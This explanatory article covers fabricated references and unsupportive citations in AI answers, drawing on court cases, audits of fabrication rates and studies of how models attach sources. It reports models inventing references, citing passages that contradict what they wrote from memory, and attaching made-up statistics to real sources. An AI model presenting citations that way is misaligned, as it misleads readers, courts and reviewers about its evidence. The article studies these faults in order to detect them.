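# Fabricated references and unsupportive sources in AI answers

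## What a citation in an AI answer asserts

Chatbots and AI search tools often cite a link, a paper's title or a court case as evidence for a statement. Some of the cited sources do not exist, and others are real but do not support the statement. People tend to call both faults "hallucination", but they arise in different ways and take different work to find. Lawyers encountered both early, and a short American court decision from April 2025 contains examples of each.

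Daniel Jaiyong An, who was representing himself in the Delaware Court of Chancery, asked the court to make the company Archblock hand over evidence, a stage of a lawsuit called discovery. The judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, looked up the decisions he relied on. His motion cited a 2017 decision, *Terramar Retail Centers v. Marion #2-Seaport Trust*, for the point that the court has broad discretion over discovery disputes (Will, 2025, *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.*). *Terramar* is a real decision, but it dealt with a request to dismiss a case, not discovery.

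The motion also quoted a sentence from another Delaware decision, *Deutsch v. ZST Digital Networks*: "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery." *Deutsch* is also a real case, but it concerned a request for an arrest warrant and does not contain the sentence. Will searched for the sentence in all the state and federal decisions in Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and found it only in An's own motion. When she asked ChatGPT for a Delaware decision containing the quotation, it directed her to *Terramar* for something similar. She therefore wrote that she suspected An of having used generative AI. An never conceded this, and replied that he had paraphrased some of the quotations and that the principles were still "directly relevant and on point". Will called that untrue and denied the motion for good.

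Every decision in Will's examples exists, so the software invented a passage in this motion, not a whole case. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a case from two years earlier, *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had invented.

### Existence and support

A citation asserts that the source exists and that it supports the statement it is cited for. *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (Will, 2025) required An to swear, for any later filing he prepared with AI, that a human had confirmed that each citation was accurate and that the authority "stands for the cited proposition".

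A *claim* is a single statement in an answer that someone can check as true or false. A *citation* is a pointer, such as a web address, bibliographic entry or case name, that an answer attaches to a claim as evidence. A *fabricated reference* is a citation to something that does not exist. An *unsupportive source* is a real source that fails to support some or all of the claim it is cited for.

The *existence check* means finding out whether the cited source exists and is the one described. A working database number is not enough, because it may belong to a different paper. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, found that one model gave the exact title of a published cardiovascular study with the database number of an orthodontics paper. The *support check* means reading the cited source to find out whether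 it backs the claim.

A fabricated reference fails both the existence check and the support check, since there is nothing to read. A source that exists may still not support the claim it is cited for. Existence is mostly a yes-or-no matter, but support comes in degrees. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses six grades, from a source on an unrelated topic to one that the citing author has reported accurately.

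Checking that a source exists and supports a claim does not establish that the claim is true, because the source itself can be wrong. A true claim can also have a fabricated or unsupportive citation. Writing about health information in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) also ask whether the source is adequate for the reader's intended use. For example, a small, old study may support a claim but still be a poor reason to change a medicine.

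Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether walking helps with sleep, and the answer includes the claim "Adults who walk for half an hour a day sleep longer", followed by three citations.

| Citation | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor (2019), "Walking and Sleep: A Trial" | Finds a published trial | Okafor's walkers slept twenty minutes longer a night than the comparison group. The citation is sound. |
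| Marsh (2021), "Daily Walking and Sleep Duration in Adults" | Finds no such paper anywhere | Nothing to read. The reference is fabricated. |
| Petrov (2017), "Daily Walking and Sleep in Adults" | Finds a published trial | Petrov timed how quickly people fell asleep and never measured how long they slept. The source is unsupportive. |

Okafor supports the claim, but the other two citations do not. Marsh is fabricated, and its title matches the claim best of the three, which is unsurprising because it didn't have to describe a real study. Petrov is about the right activity and people but a slightly different outcome, and a reader who reads only the title would have no reason to doubt it.

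### Where the citations come from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. When a user asks for a reference and the model has no documents to work from, it generates the reference like any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Researchers call this answering from memory, though the model has no list of papers to search, only statistical traces of its training text.

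Those traces are strong for famous works and weak for obscure ones. In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supply 100 computer-science references and checked them by hand. References to more heavily cited papers were more accurate, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word. Below that, it filled the gaps with plausible material. When Niimi asked for papers on a marketing technique, the model returned a well-formatted 2010 article that does not exist, with authors, part of a title and a journal name that seem to come from separate real publications. Marsh (2021) is the same kind of reference. It combines a surname, a recent year and a title made of the words in the question, because those are what usually come next in a sentence of that kind.

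Newer models fabricate references less often, but they still do it. Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked 26 models, without web search, to supply it. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in any of four bibliographic indexes. For the five models first released in 2026, the figure was 35.3%.

A model citing from memory can also give a real source that does not support the claim, and in some fields this is more common than fabrication. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) examined 5,140 citations to numbered legal norms from 15 models. Of the cited norms, 1.6% did not exist, while 45.2% were real but did not support the claim. A likely reason is that a legal system has so many numbered laws that a wrong guess at a number often matches a real one, whereas a wrong guess at a paper's title rarely does.

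The other way to produce a citation is to look for sources first. A *search-augmented model* is a language model that retrieves documents and writes its answer with them available. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses that name only for systems that search once per question and calls those that search in many steps *deep research agents*, but both kinds retrieve documents before they write.

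With retrieval, ordinary code can rule out most fabricated references. The librarian Aaron Tay describes how specialised academic search tools can do this. The system fetches records from an index of real papers and gives each a short tag. The model drafts an answer and puts tags after its claims. A script then compares every tag with the list of fetched records and sends the draft back if one does not match. The script also builds the reference list from the index, so the model never writes a title and cannot invent one. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools through a checking service and found errors in dates and titles but no invented paper. The test was small, and the method depends on the quality of the index.

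Not every product with a search function works so strictly. Rao and colleagues collected the web addresses that ten commercial models and agents cited with search available. Depending on the system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses were dead and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, so they probably never existed. Rao and colleagues suspect that some systems produce addresses without tying them to search results, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the systems' internals.

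Tay's script cannot compare the claim with the paper. A search for walking and sleep will correctly return Petrov, and the tag on Petrov will pass even if the model misreads the paper, overstates its result or ignores it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether models ignore the documents they cite. They took questions that a model had answered from retrieved passages, changed the relevant fact in those passages (moving a date by a few decades, for example) and asked again. If the model repeated the original fact instead of giving the altered one, it was answering from memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims tested came from memory, and the four larger models still attached a citation to at least 89% of those claims, sending the reader to a passage that contradicted them. Outside the experiment, the passage and the model's memory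 will often agree, so the citation will pass a support check and the reader will be harmed only in the cases where they differ.

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) partially explains how a model can cite a document it has not used. Van Dort and Heuss gave one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same question with a relevant document and then with an irrelevant one. They swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the two runs to see which ones switched the citation on or off. Much depended on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the point where it wrote the answer mattered less than they had expected. This suggests that the model produces the citation by a process running alongside the answer, with matching names as a main cue. The experiment covered simple one-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.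 If they work the same way, one would expect them to cite a paper like Petrov, which shares nearly every word with the question.

*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) gives the cleanest comparison of the two routes. It tested one model, Claude Sonnet 5, on how the magnetic moments are arranged in 18 materials. The model answered from memory, then with the abstracts from a single literature search, then as an agent that searched repeatedly and read papers. When it answered from memory, none of the cited titles led to a paper in a quarter of the answers that could be checked. Where a cited paper was real and had an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time. Contradictions fell to 5% with one search and 7% with the full agent. When citations went wrong in these two searching conditions, the more common fault was that the abstract did not address the claim at all, as in Petrov's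 case. An AI judge produced these rates from abstracts alone, and it erred on 8 of 31 hard cases that Sun and Peng had labelled by hand, so the small gap between 5% and 7% should carry little weight.

### The people who check

Four groups of people do most of the checking, and ordinary readers are the largest and worst equipped. Peng and Feng point out that these readers may lack the time, database access or knowledge of the field needed to check whether a source supports a claim. They suggest that a citation may then work as a signal to stop looking. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but it fits the effort involved. Anyone can search for Marsh's title in a minute, while the Petrov paper may be behind a paywall, and checking it requires some idea of what a sleep study measures.

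Paid raters check citations by reading an answer beside its sources and recording a verdict. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), human raters found that 74.5% of citations from the AI search engines of the day fully supported the statements they accompanied. Developers also use human ratings to train models, so raters' verdicts affect more than the answers being rated.

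Peer reviewers and editors know their field, which helps them judge whether a source supports a claim, but they face long reference lists and manuscripts that may reflect the habits of dozens of authors. Judges and opposing lawyers have the strongest reasons to check citations. An opponent gains by finding a bad one, and Archblock's lawyers had told the court that An's motion contained made-up authority. According to Hicks, by November 2026 a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 2,000 court decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material.

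It is easier to prove that a reference was fabricated than that a real source doesn't support a claim. Anyone can repeat a search that finds no such paper, and the author can say little in defense. That also makes fabrication easier to punish. Tay reports that the preprint server arXiv now threatens a one-year ban where there is "incontrovertible evidence" that an author did not check AI output, and its examples include invented references. An unsupportive source leaves room for argument, because its defender can say, as An did, that the wording was loose but the principle sound.

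Lawyers in a later case before the same judge tried much the same thing. After their opponents pointed out invented citations and quotations in an AI-revised brief, the lawyers filed a corrected version the next day. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, found that the correction had removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The brief still cited one real decision for a general point about the financial interests of fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others), though that decision concerned the use of company money for private benefit. The lawyers insisted that their authorities "are real" and supported the argument. The claim that they were real addressed only whether the cases existed. Will ordered the lawyer who signed the brief to explain in an affidavit why the quotation marks had been removed and the legal propositions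 kept.

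## References to sources that do not exist

The lawyers in *Leiske* could at least reply that the cases they cited were real, a defense that isn't available for a fabricated reference. But it can be hard to say which references are fabricated, because an invented one often contains real names, a real journal or a working link.

### What counts as fabricated

Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, break a reference into its title, authors, link or identifier, venue (the journal or conference) and year. The reference is "hallucinated", in their term, if no authoritative record satisfies all the essential fields. They write the test as a product:

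S = c(title) × c(authors) × c(identifier) × c(venue) × c(year)

Each c is 1 if the field agrees with the record and 0 if it does not, so a single clear mismatch makes S zero. All fields must match the same record, so a reference that takes its title from one paper and its authors from another fails, although both papers exist. This is a *composite reference*, a fabricated reference that contains parts of real ones.

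To match a source, a reference must have the same title word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation. It may shorten authors' names to initials or "et al.", and it may omit page numbers. The year may be off by up to two if a preprint was later published in a journal.

A reference with the right title and several made-up coauthors still fails. A reader could find the paper, so the reference needs correcting more than deleting. Topaz and colleagues instead call a reference fabricated only if its title matches no indexed paper. Among the references in their test that led to a real paper, only about half had the right author list. In the others, the first author was usually correct and the model had made up the rest. Requiring every field to match could raise the fabrication rate they measured from 55.4% to as high as 83%.

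A search can also fail to find a reference that exists. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) had an AI model with web search recheck 75 references that had no good match in three bibliographic databases, and eight turned out to be real.

### Five types of fabricated reference

GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and bad citations, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, one of the most prestigious AI conferences. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 fabricated references that had passed peer review, with notes on which parts of each are real. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these references into five types, by the fault a person checking the reference would notice most easily.

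| Type | Share | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total fabrication | 66% | A 2021 journal article on avatars in virtual environments, by "John Smith and Jane Doe" | The journal has no such article, and the link is false |
| Partial attribute corruption | 27% | A 2020 article on power system stability, by nine named engineers | The nine did publish together that year, but the title, volume and pages are wrong |
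| Identifier hijacking | 4% | "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL", with a preprint number | The number opens a different paper by other people |
| Placeholder | 2% | A driving benchmark by "Firstname Lastname and Others" | Nobody filled in the template |
| Semantic hallucination | 1% | "Progress in mechanistic interpretability" (2023), by N. Nanda | The researcher Neel Nanda wrote similar articles that year, but none with this title |

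The shares depend heavily on how Ansari assigned the labels. "Semantic hallucination" means an invented title that suits the field, which describes most of the list. Its share is 1% only because some other fault was usually more obvious. Ansari also gave every reference a second label, which was semantic hallucination for 63 of the 100 and identifier hijacking for 29. Because the coding procedure required two labels for each reference, it was almost inevitable that all 100 would combine two types of fault, which Ansari presents as a critical finding. Ansari also worked alone, so there are no second coder's judgments to compare.

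The distinction between total fabrication and partial corruption is the least secure. Ansari's examples of total fabrication include "Mineclip", a supposed 2022 preprint whose number leads to an unrelated paper. The researchers who cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", from 2021. Both references list Mehdi Azabou as first author. The fake was therefore a badly damaged version of a real reference, and some of the other 65 may be too, though nobody can say what the originals were.

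Ansari suggests that a model may also copy a fake that was already in its training text. The evidence is one fake reference that appears in both a NeurIPS paper and the first version of an earlier preprint. But both are called "NFL-BA" and concern near-field light bundle adjustment, so they are probably two versions of one project, and the authors may have carried their own bad reference forward. Topaz and colleagues tested the idea more directly, using 69 passages that were each missing a reference. In 50 of them, the reference in the published text had been fabricated. The models rarely reproduced these fakes, and when they fabricated a reference, it was generally a new one.

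### Why composite references look right

Two of the references on GPTZero's list consist entirely of real details, wrongly combined. One attributes a paper called "DeepFM" to Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba, at a 2015 conference. The paper exists, and Kingma and Ba did publish at that conference in 2015, but they did not write "DeepFM". The other reference combines one paper's authors with a second paper's title and a third paper's preprint number.

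People tend to check a reference one part at a time, by whether each part looks familiar. Ansari suggests that a hurried reviewer checks whether the title suits the subject, whether the link opens and whether the names are familiar. A composite reference can pass all three checks because each part comes from the literature of the field. Reviewers find the error only if they open the record and compare every part of the reference with it. Familiar names may even make the error harder to catch, since a reviewer who knows that Kingma and Ba are real and eminent has less reason to look them up.

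A model that has learned which names, venues and phrases go together in a field will produce combinations that seem right to people who learned the same associations. Ansari calls this a deception strategy, but the learned associations are enough to explain it.

### How a model writes a reference from memory

References have a rigid form: names, a title, a venue, a year and some numbers. Models learn this form very well from the many examples in their training text, and they can fill it with wrong content. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine open models write about 108,000 references on 50 computer-science topics, in eight citation styles. The choice of style changed the error rate by less than four percentage points in any field of the reference, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

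A model writes a reference one piece at a time. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as combining words that are likely in a given field, such as the surname Vaswani, the venue NeurIPS and the usual technical terms. This works for a famous paper because the training text repeats its record so often that one continuation is much more likely than any other. For an obscure paper, many continuations may be about equally likely, but the model still has to write something. The most likely surname may belong to one paper while the most likely title words belong to several others. Each choice also affects the next, so a wrong first author tends to be followed by coauthors and a topic that fit that author.

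If that account is right, accuracy should rise with the number of times a paper appears in the training text. Niimi tested this on GPT-4.1, using citation counts as a stand-in because nobody outside the developer can count how often a paper appears in the model's training data. Niimi asked the model to name five recent papers on each of twenty topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 pointed to a real paper but had errors, and 17 matched no real paper. Niimi then scored how closely the references that matched a real paper resembled the true records. The score rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), so it rose about as much between 10 and 100 citations as between 100 and 1,000.

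A curve fitted to these scores has its midpoint at about 90 citations, where Niimi places the change from making up a record to recalling it. The upper threshold, 1,248, is only the citation count of the least-cited paper in the cluster of nearly perfect records, and the records for some papers with far more citations still contained errors. The original paper on retrieval-augmented generation had 12,218 citations, and GPT-4.1 gave it the wrong final author, venue, year and pages.

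Accuracy also differed by field. Titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citations rose, while coauthors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. This makes sense because people who discuss a paper mention its title and first author, and the full author list seldom appears outside a bibliography. Chen and colleagues also found that author lists were the weakest field across their nine models. Even Qwen2.5-32B, which had the best overall record, got only 13% of author lists right when asked for fifteen references, compared with 40% of titles.

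The publication year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi infers that the model does not recall the year and instead picks one typical for the topic. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4.1 often followed the sample record in the prompt, which had the year 2023. The prompt also asked for recent papers, and of the six faulty records from this test that Niimi prints in full, five are dated 2023.

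Even a famous paper can be cited incorrectly, because a model can blend similar records. Ian Goodfellow is the lead author of two much-cited papers with almost the same title, "Generative Adversarial Nets" and "Generative Adversarial Networks", and other researchers have written surveys of the subject. GPT-4.1 produced a reference with Goodfellow's coauthors and a title ending in "A Review and New Perspectives", a phrase that appears in neither paper's title.

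If models recall real references and make up false ones, the false ones should change from one attempt to the next. Naser gave each model the same prompts three times. Of the references that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched a real paper, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. Some prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from, which would also make real references recur, so the true difference may be smaller.

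The model's internal activity also carries some trace of the difference. Chen and colleagues fed finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B and trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to tell correct fields from false ones using only that activity. The probes did well on the field they were trained on. For example, a probe trained on author lists ranked a correct list above a false one about nine times in ten, but it was close to guessing on titles or years. So there seems to be no single internal signal that a reference is false, which fits the way composites mix correct and false parts. The probes were applied to references that the model had already written, however, so the results do not show that a warning was available before it wrote them.

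Memory still matters when a model can search. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full bibliographic record. Accuracy across the fields of the record was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the gap to reliance on memory, although very new papers are also harder for a search engine to find.

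### How much the model and the prompt matter

The most quoted figures are old. According to Rao and colleagues, Walters and Wilder found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. The 2026 models that Topaz and colleagues tested fabricated references about twice as often as GPT-4 did then, but the tasks were very different. Walters and Wilder asked for short literature reviews, so a model could cite the papers it could recall best. Topaz and colleagues gave models no such choice, and most of the gaps in their test had held fake references, so those gaps had no correct reference to recall.

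In a 2026 audit, Naser compared ten mostly small and mid-sized models from seven developers on topics in four academic fields, then searched for each of the 69,557 references collected in three databases. Each reference received a match score from 0 to 100, based mainly on its title and partly on its authors and year, and Naser counted those below 80 as hallucinated. By that rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

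These headline rates are probably too high. When Naser rechecked 75 references with scores between 65 and 79, 71 were genuine. Counting all references in that band as real lowers the range to 9.3–23.8%, and the combined rate for all ten models from 42% to 17%. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's small model improved greatly between generations, but the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% to 56.8%, and the newer version was still slightly worse when references scoring 65 to 79 counted as real.

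Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent them, since only 6% of the hallucinated ones resembled nothing in the databases. Ansari reports 66% total fabrication, but part of the difference comes from the method. More than half of Naser's hallucinated references are in the band where almost all references proved genuine. For the rest, resemblance is weak evidence of distortion, because a wholly invented title made of a field's standard terms will resemble some real title in a large enough database.

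Under the strict rule, the models hallucinated 74.1% of references when the prompt asked for recent advances, compared with 55.0% when it asked for the most important and influential papers. All ten models did worse on requests for recent advances. Both figures are above the overall rate, apparently because that rate also includes the prompts that supplied a list of papers.

The audit also included a control in which the prompt asked the models to explain a topic and told them not to cite specific papers. None of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. Naser takes this as evidence that prompts induce fabrication and that models have no intrinsic tendency towards it, but the result shows only that the models can follow the instruction. It doesn't show what they do when a user says nothing about references.

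Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, varied the request more systematically. They put 144 questions to four models without search and checked 17,443 references. With a plain request, they could confirm that 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references existed. When they required papers published within a set period, typically the five years up to 2025, that share fell to 11.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 23.5% to 1.9%. The models followed the date rule, with at most 2.6% of any model's references dated outside the period, but they mostly failed to name real papers.

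Models also tend to be less accurate when asked for more references. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was highest for the first two references in a list and then dropped sharply. For Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, the share of correct titles fell from 53% when they asked for five references to 34% when they asked for fifteen. Zhao and colleagues found an exception in Claude Sonnet, which did better when they asked for eight references in the form of a literature survey, with 47.5% confirmed. A survey probably gives a model more room to cite famous papers.

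A model can also decline to give a reference, but few do so often. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, 24 of the 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1%, with the explanation that it could not supply reliable details, and so had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%. When it did give references, 21.3% were fabricated.

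## Real sources that do not support the claim

Deciding whether a real source backs a claim requires a working definition of support.

### What support means

A source supports a claim if a reader who had only that source could properly say "according to this source", followed by the claim. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed this test for computer-generated text in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. In their formal version, the judge is a "generic hearer", an ordinary listener with no inside knowledge of the speaker, and whoever runs the test decides how confident that listener must be.

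A claim has to be complete before anyone can check whether a source supports it. Rashkin and colleagues imagine a chatbot that is discussing George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and says "he was 25 years old". The earlier conversation shows that the full claim is that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. A Wikipedia paragraph with his date of birth and the album's release date supports this claim without mentioning his age, because a reader can do the subtraction. Support also depends a little on what the reader already knows. A page that lists films of 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only for a reader who knows that those three films make up the trilogy.

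The test for support deliberately ignores whether the claim is true. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the claim that the capital of Germany is Berlin. If an answer cites a page about Berlin's nightlife for this claim, the claim is true but the source doesn't support it. An out-of-date atlas that gives Bonn as the capital would support a false claim. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Nelson Liu and colleagues apply the same test to AI search engines. They point out that truth is hard to judge for all but the simplest claims, whereas a supportive citation lets readers draw their own conclusions.

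### Six grades of support

In *Understanding before verifying*, Yifan He and colleagues distinguish six grades of support. They devised the grades for citations in library and information science journals, but the definitions don't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the citing sentence.

Okafor (2019), the invented trial of walking and sleep, can illustrate all six. Suppose Okafor recruited 200 adults, had half of them walk for 30 minutes a day for eight weeks, and measured only how long everyone slept and how often they woke. The walkers slept twenty minutes longer a night than the comparison group and woke slightly more often.

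| Grade | Claim that cites Okafor | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Zinc tablets shorten a cold. | The trial has nothing to do with colds. |
| Peripheral | People who walk daily take fewer sleeping pills. | The topic is close, but Okafor never asked about pills. |
| Misreported | Adults who walk daily sleep an hour longer. | Okafor found a gain of twenty minutes. |
| Contradicted | Adults who walk daily wake less often at night. | Okafor's walkers woke more often. |
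| Partially supported | Adults who walk daily sleep longer, and the gain lasts for years. | The trial ran for eight weeks. |
| Accurate | In an eight-week trial, adults who walked daily slept about twenty minutes longer. | The claim matches the finding. |

He and colleagues count partial support as a minor error and the four grades above it as major errors. Petrov (2017), the trial that never measured how long people slept, would count as peripheral.

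The grades are in order of priority, so a citation that fits more than one gets whichever comes first. Citing Okafor for the claim that daily walkers "sleep an hour longer and wake less often" misreports one finding and contradicts another, so the citation gets the grade "misreported". It is doubtful that this order identifies the most serious error first, as He and colleagues say it does. A reader who believes a contradicted claim learns the reverse of what Okafor found, while an unrelated source is unlikely to fool anyone who opens it. The order makes more sense as a rough measure of how far the source is from the subject of the claim.

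Major and minor errors can also be hard to tell apart. Okafor never discussed whether the gain lasts for years. One grader might call that half of the claim peripheral, which is a major error, and another might call the claim sound but stretched too far, which is a minor one.

### The MisciteBench categories

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *BIBAGENT*, sort bad citations by what went wrong, without ranking how bad they are. Their test set for automated checkers, MisciteBench, contains 6,350 miscitations of papers from 254 fields. It has five categories, each with a question, and a checker asks the questions in this order and stops at the first failure:

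1. Attribution and traceability: can a reader find the source and credit the right author?
2. Citation validity: is the source fit to serve as evidence? A retracted paper is not, and neither is a review that someone cites as if it were an original experiment.
3. Content misrepresentation: does the source, read in context, contain what the citing sentence attributes to it?
4. Scope extrapolation: does the sentence apply a sound finding to people, settings or tasks that the study did not cover?
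5. Evidence characterization: does the sentence overstate the type or strength of the evidence, for instance by presenting a correlation as a cause?

The existence check covers attribution. Neither check covers validity, because a sentence that accurately reports a retracted trial still passes the "according to" test. The other three categories concern support, but they divide it differently from the six grades. Content misrepresentation includes almost everything that He and colleagues call a major error, so an unrelated paper gets the same label as one that contradicts the claim. Partial support is split between the remaining two categories. "The gain lasts for years" is scope extrapolation, while "Okafor proved beyond doubt that walking lengthens sleep" mischaracterizes the evidence.

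Li and colleagues report that the five categories were enough to label every case in MisciteBench. This is weak evidence that the list is complete, because they had an AI model write the cases to fit the categories, five per category for each source paper. The fact that they drew up the categories after auditing hundreds of real miscitations is stronger evidence.

### Citation precision and citation recall

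Grades apply to one citation at a time. To score whole answers, Liu and colleagues introduced two measures in 2023. *Citation precision* is the share of an answer's citations that support their claims:

precision = (F + P) / N

N is the number of citations, and F is the number that fully support their claim. P is the number that support only part of a claim, where the claim's citations fully support it together but none does so alone. Without P, an answer would lose points for citing two sources that each support half of a sentence.

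*Citation recall* is the share of an answer's checkable claims that their citations fully support:

recall = S / C

C is the number of checkable claims, and S is the number of those claims that their citations together fully support. Suppose a chatbot answers a question about walking with five claims and six citations, all to real papers.

| Claim | Citations | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Adults who walk for half an hour a day sleep longer. | Okafor, Petrov | Okafor full, Petrov none |
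| 2. Daily walks also lift mood and lower blood pressure. | Lindqvist, Brandt | Lindqvist for mood only, Brandt for blood pressure only |
| 3. Walkers fall asleep sooner. | Okafor | None |
| 4. Evening walks do not harm sleep, even just before bed. | Haddad | Partial: Haddad's walkers finished three hours before bed |
| 5. Sleep clinics often recommend walking. | None | None |

Okafor is the only citation that fully supports its claim, claim 1, so F is 1. Lindqvist and Brandt each partly support claim 2 and together fully support it, so P is 2. Haddad partly supports claim 4, but no other citation supports the rest of that claim, so Haddad doesn't count. Precision is (1 + 2) / 6, or 50%. Only claims 1 and 2 have full support, so recall is 2 / 5, or 40%.

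Suppose Petrov found that walkers fell asleep sooner. If the chatbot had cited Petrov for claim 3 instead of claim 1, precision would have been 67% and recall 60%, with the same text and list of sources.

Either measure is easy to raise in a way that lowers the other. An answer that cited every page on the internet for every claim would have high recall and very low precision. If the chatbot had given only Okafor's citation on claim 1, precision would have been 100% and recall 20%. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two, which is 44% for the answer in the table.

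Studies sometimes count different things. Liu and colleagues scored whole sentences, because there is no agreed definition of a single claim, and they treated nearly every sentence about the world as checkable, even "The Pope is Catholic". *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) uses "recall" differently, to mean the share of known correct citations that a method finds. If those citations were the five papers in the example, the chatbot would score 100% for finding all five, even though most of its claims lack support.

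### How a model attaches the wrong source

The simplest cause is a search that returns pages on the right topic without the answer. One question in the 2023 study asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, and the search results were mostly about biological evolution. Bing Chat copied sentences from those pages, so its citations were supportive but its answer did not address the question. A model that does answer such a question has to add claims that are not in the pages, and any citation it attaches to those claims will be unsupportive. Liu and colleagues suspect that poor search results also explain why recall varied with the type of question. Recall was 63.4% for questions with a short factual answer on Wikipedia, but 44.3% for essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, which usually have no ready answer online.

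A model may also merge several pages and credit only one. If it reads both Okafor and Petrov, writes "walkers fall asleep sooner and sleep longer" and cites only Okafor, a reader who opens Okafor's paper will find evidence for half of the sentence. Nelson Liu says in *Generative Search Engines* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the search engines in the study did well when they could copy from a page and struggled to combine several.

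In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in three open-source deep research systems. These systems divide the work among several models, called agents. One searches, another writes notes on the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report. The researchers had an AI judge compare sentences from each agent with the material that agent had received, so they could trace an error to the agent that introduced it. The judge agreed with human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences.

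Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 62.0% of the sentences in summaries that covered all the pages from a search. The comparison is a little unfair, since copying an extract is easier than writing a summary. But in MS-Agent, another system that runs on different models, only 0.9% of the sentences in single-page summaries were faulty.

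Hirsch and colleagues then ran a better test by changing AI-Q itself. They gave the orchestrator the single-page extracts instead of the merged notes. Over 50 questions, citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, and the quality of the reports barely changed. The standard errors were between two and four points, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

Most of the faulty sentences from AI-Q's note-writing agent contained claims that its material did not support at all. In the third system, TrajectoryKit, which runs on a smaller model, the orchestrator repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to real sources that did not contain them. In one case, a search agent made up a claim early on, and later agents passed it on unchanged.

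Any of these steps can drop a qualification. For example, Haddad's walkers finished three hours before bed. If a search tool extracts the result but leaves out that condition, the model that writes the answer has no basis for limiting the claim. Hirsch and colleagues checked extracts for this kind of lost context and found it in 3.8% of AI-Q's and 6.4% of MS-Agent's. These rates are low, but they cover only the extraction step, and each later summary could also drop the condition.

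### Claims that come before their sources

A model can also write a claim first and then look for a source, and some systems are designed to do this. According to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of methods for backing generated text with evidence, 18% of the methods that draw on outside documents look for evidence after writing, while 58% retrieve it first.

Saxena and colleagues compared methods that add citations after writing an answer with methods that cite while writing. Nearly all the methods used the same small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and two library experts judged samples of the output. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of answers when the method added citations afterwards, and in 69% when it cited while writing. Part of the gap may come from the setup. In one of the four datasets, for example, the methods that cited afterwards only had to find a source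 for a finished statement, while the others also had to generate the statement. Still, the result suggests that the order matters less than whether the system compares the claim with the source at some point.

A model may skip that comparison even when it has the documents, as in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, where models answered from memory and cited a passage anyway. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization* and distinguish support from *faithfulness*. A citation is faithful only if the document supports the claim and also influenced what the model wrote. If the model makes a claim about Berlin from memory and then cites a page that confirms it, the citation is supportive but unfaithful. If the model cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is unsupportive as well.

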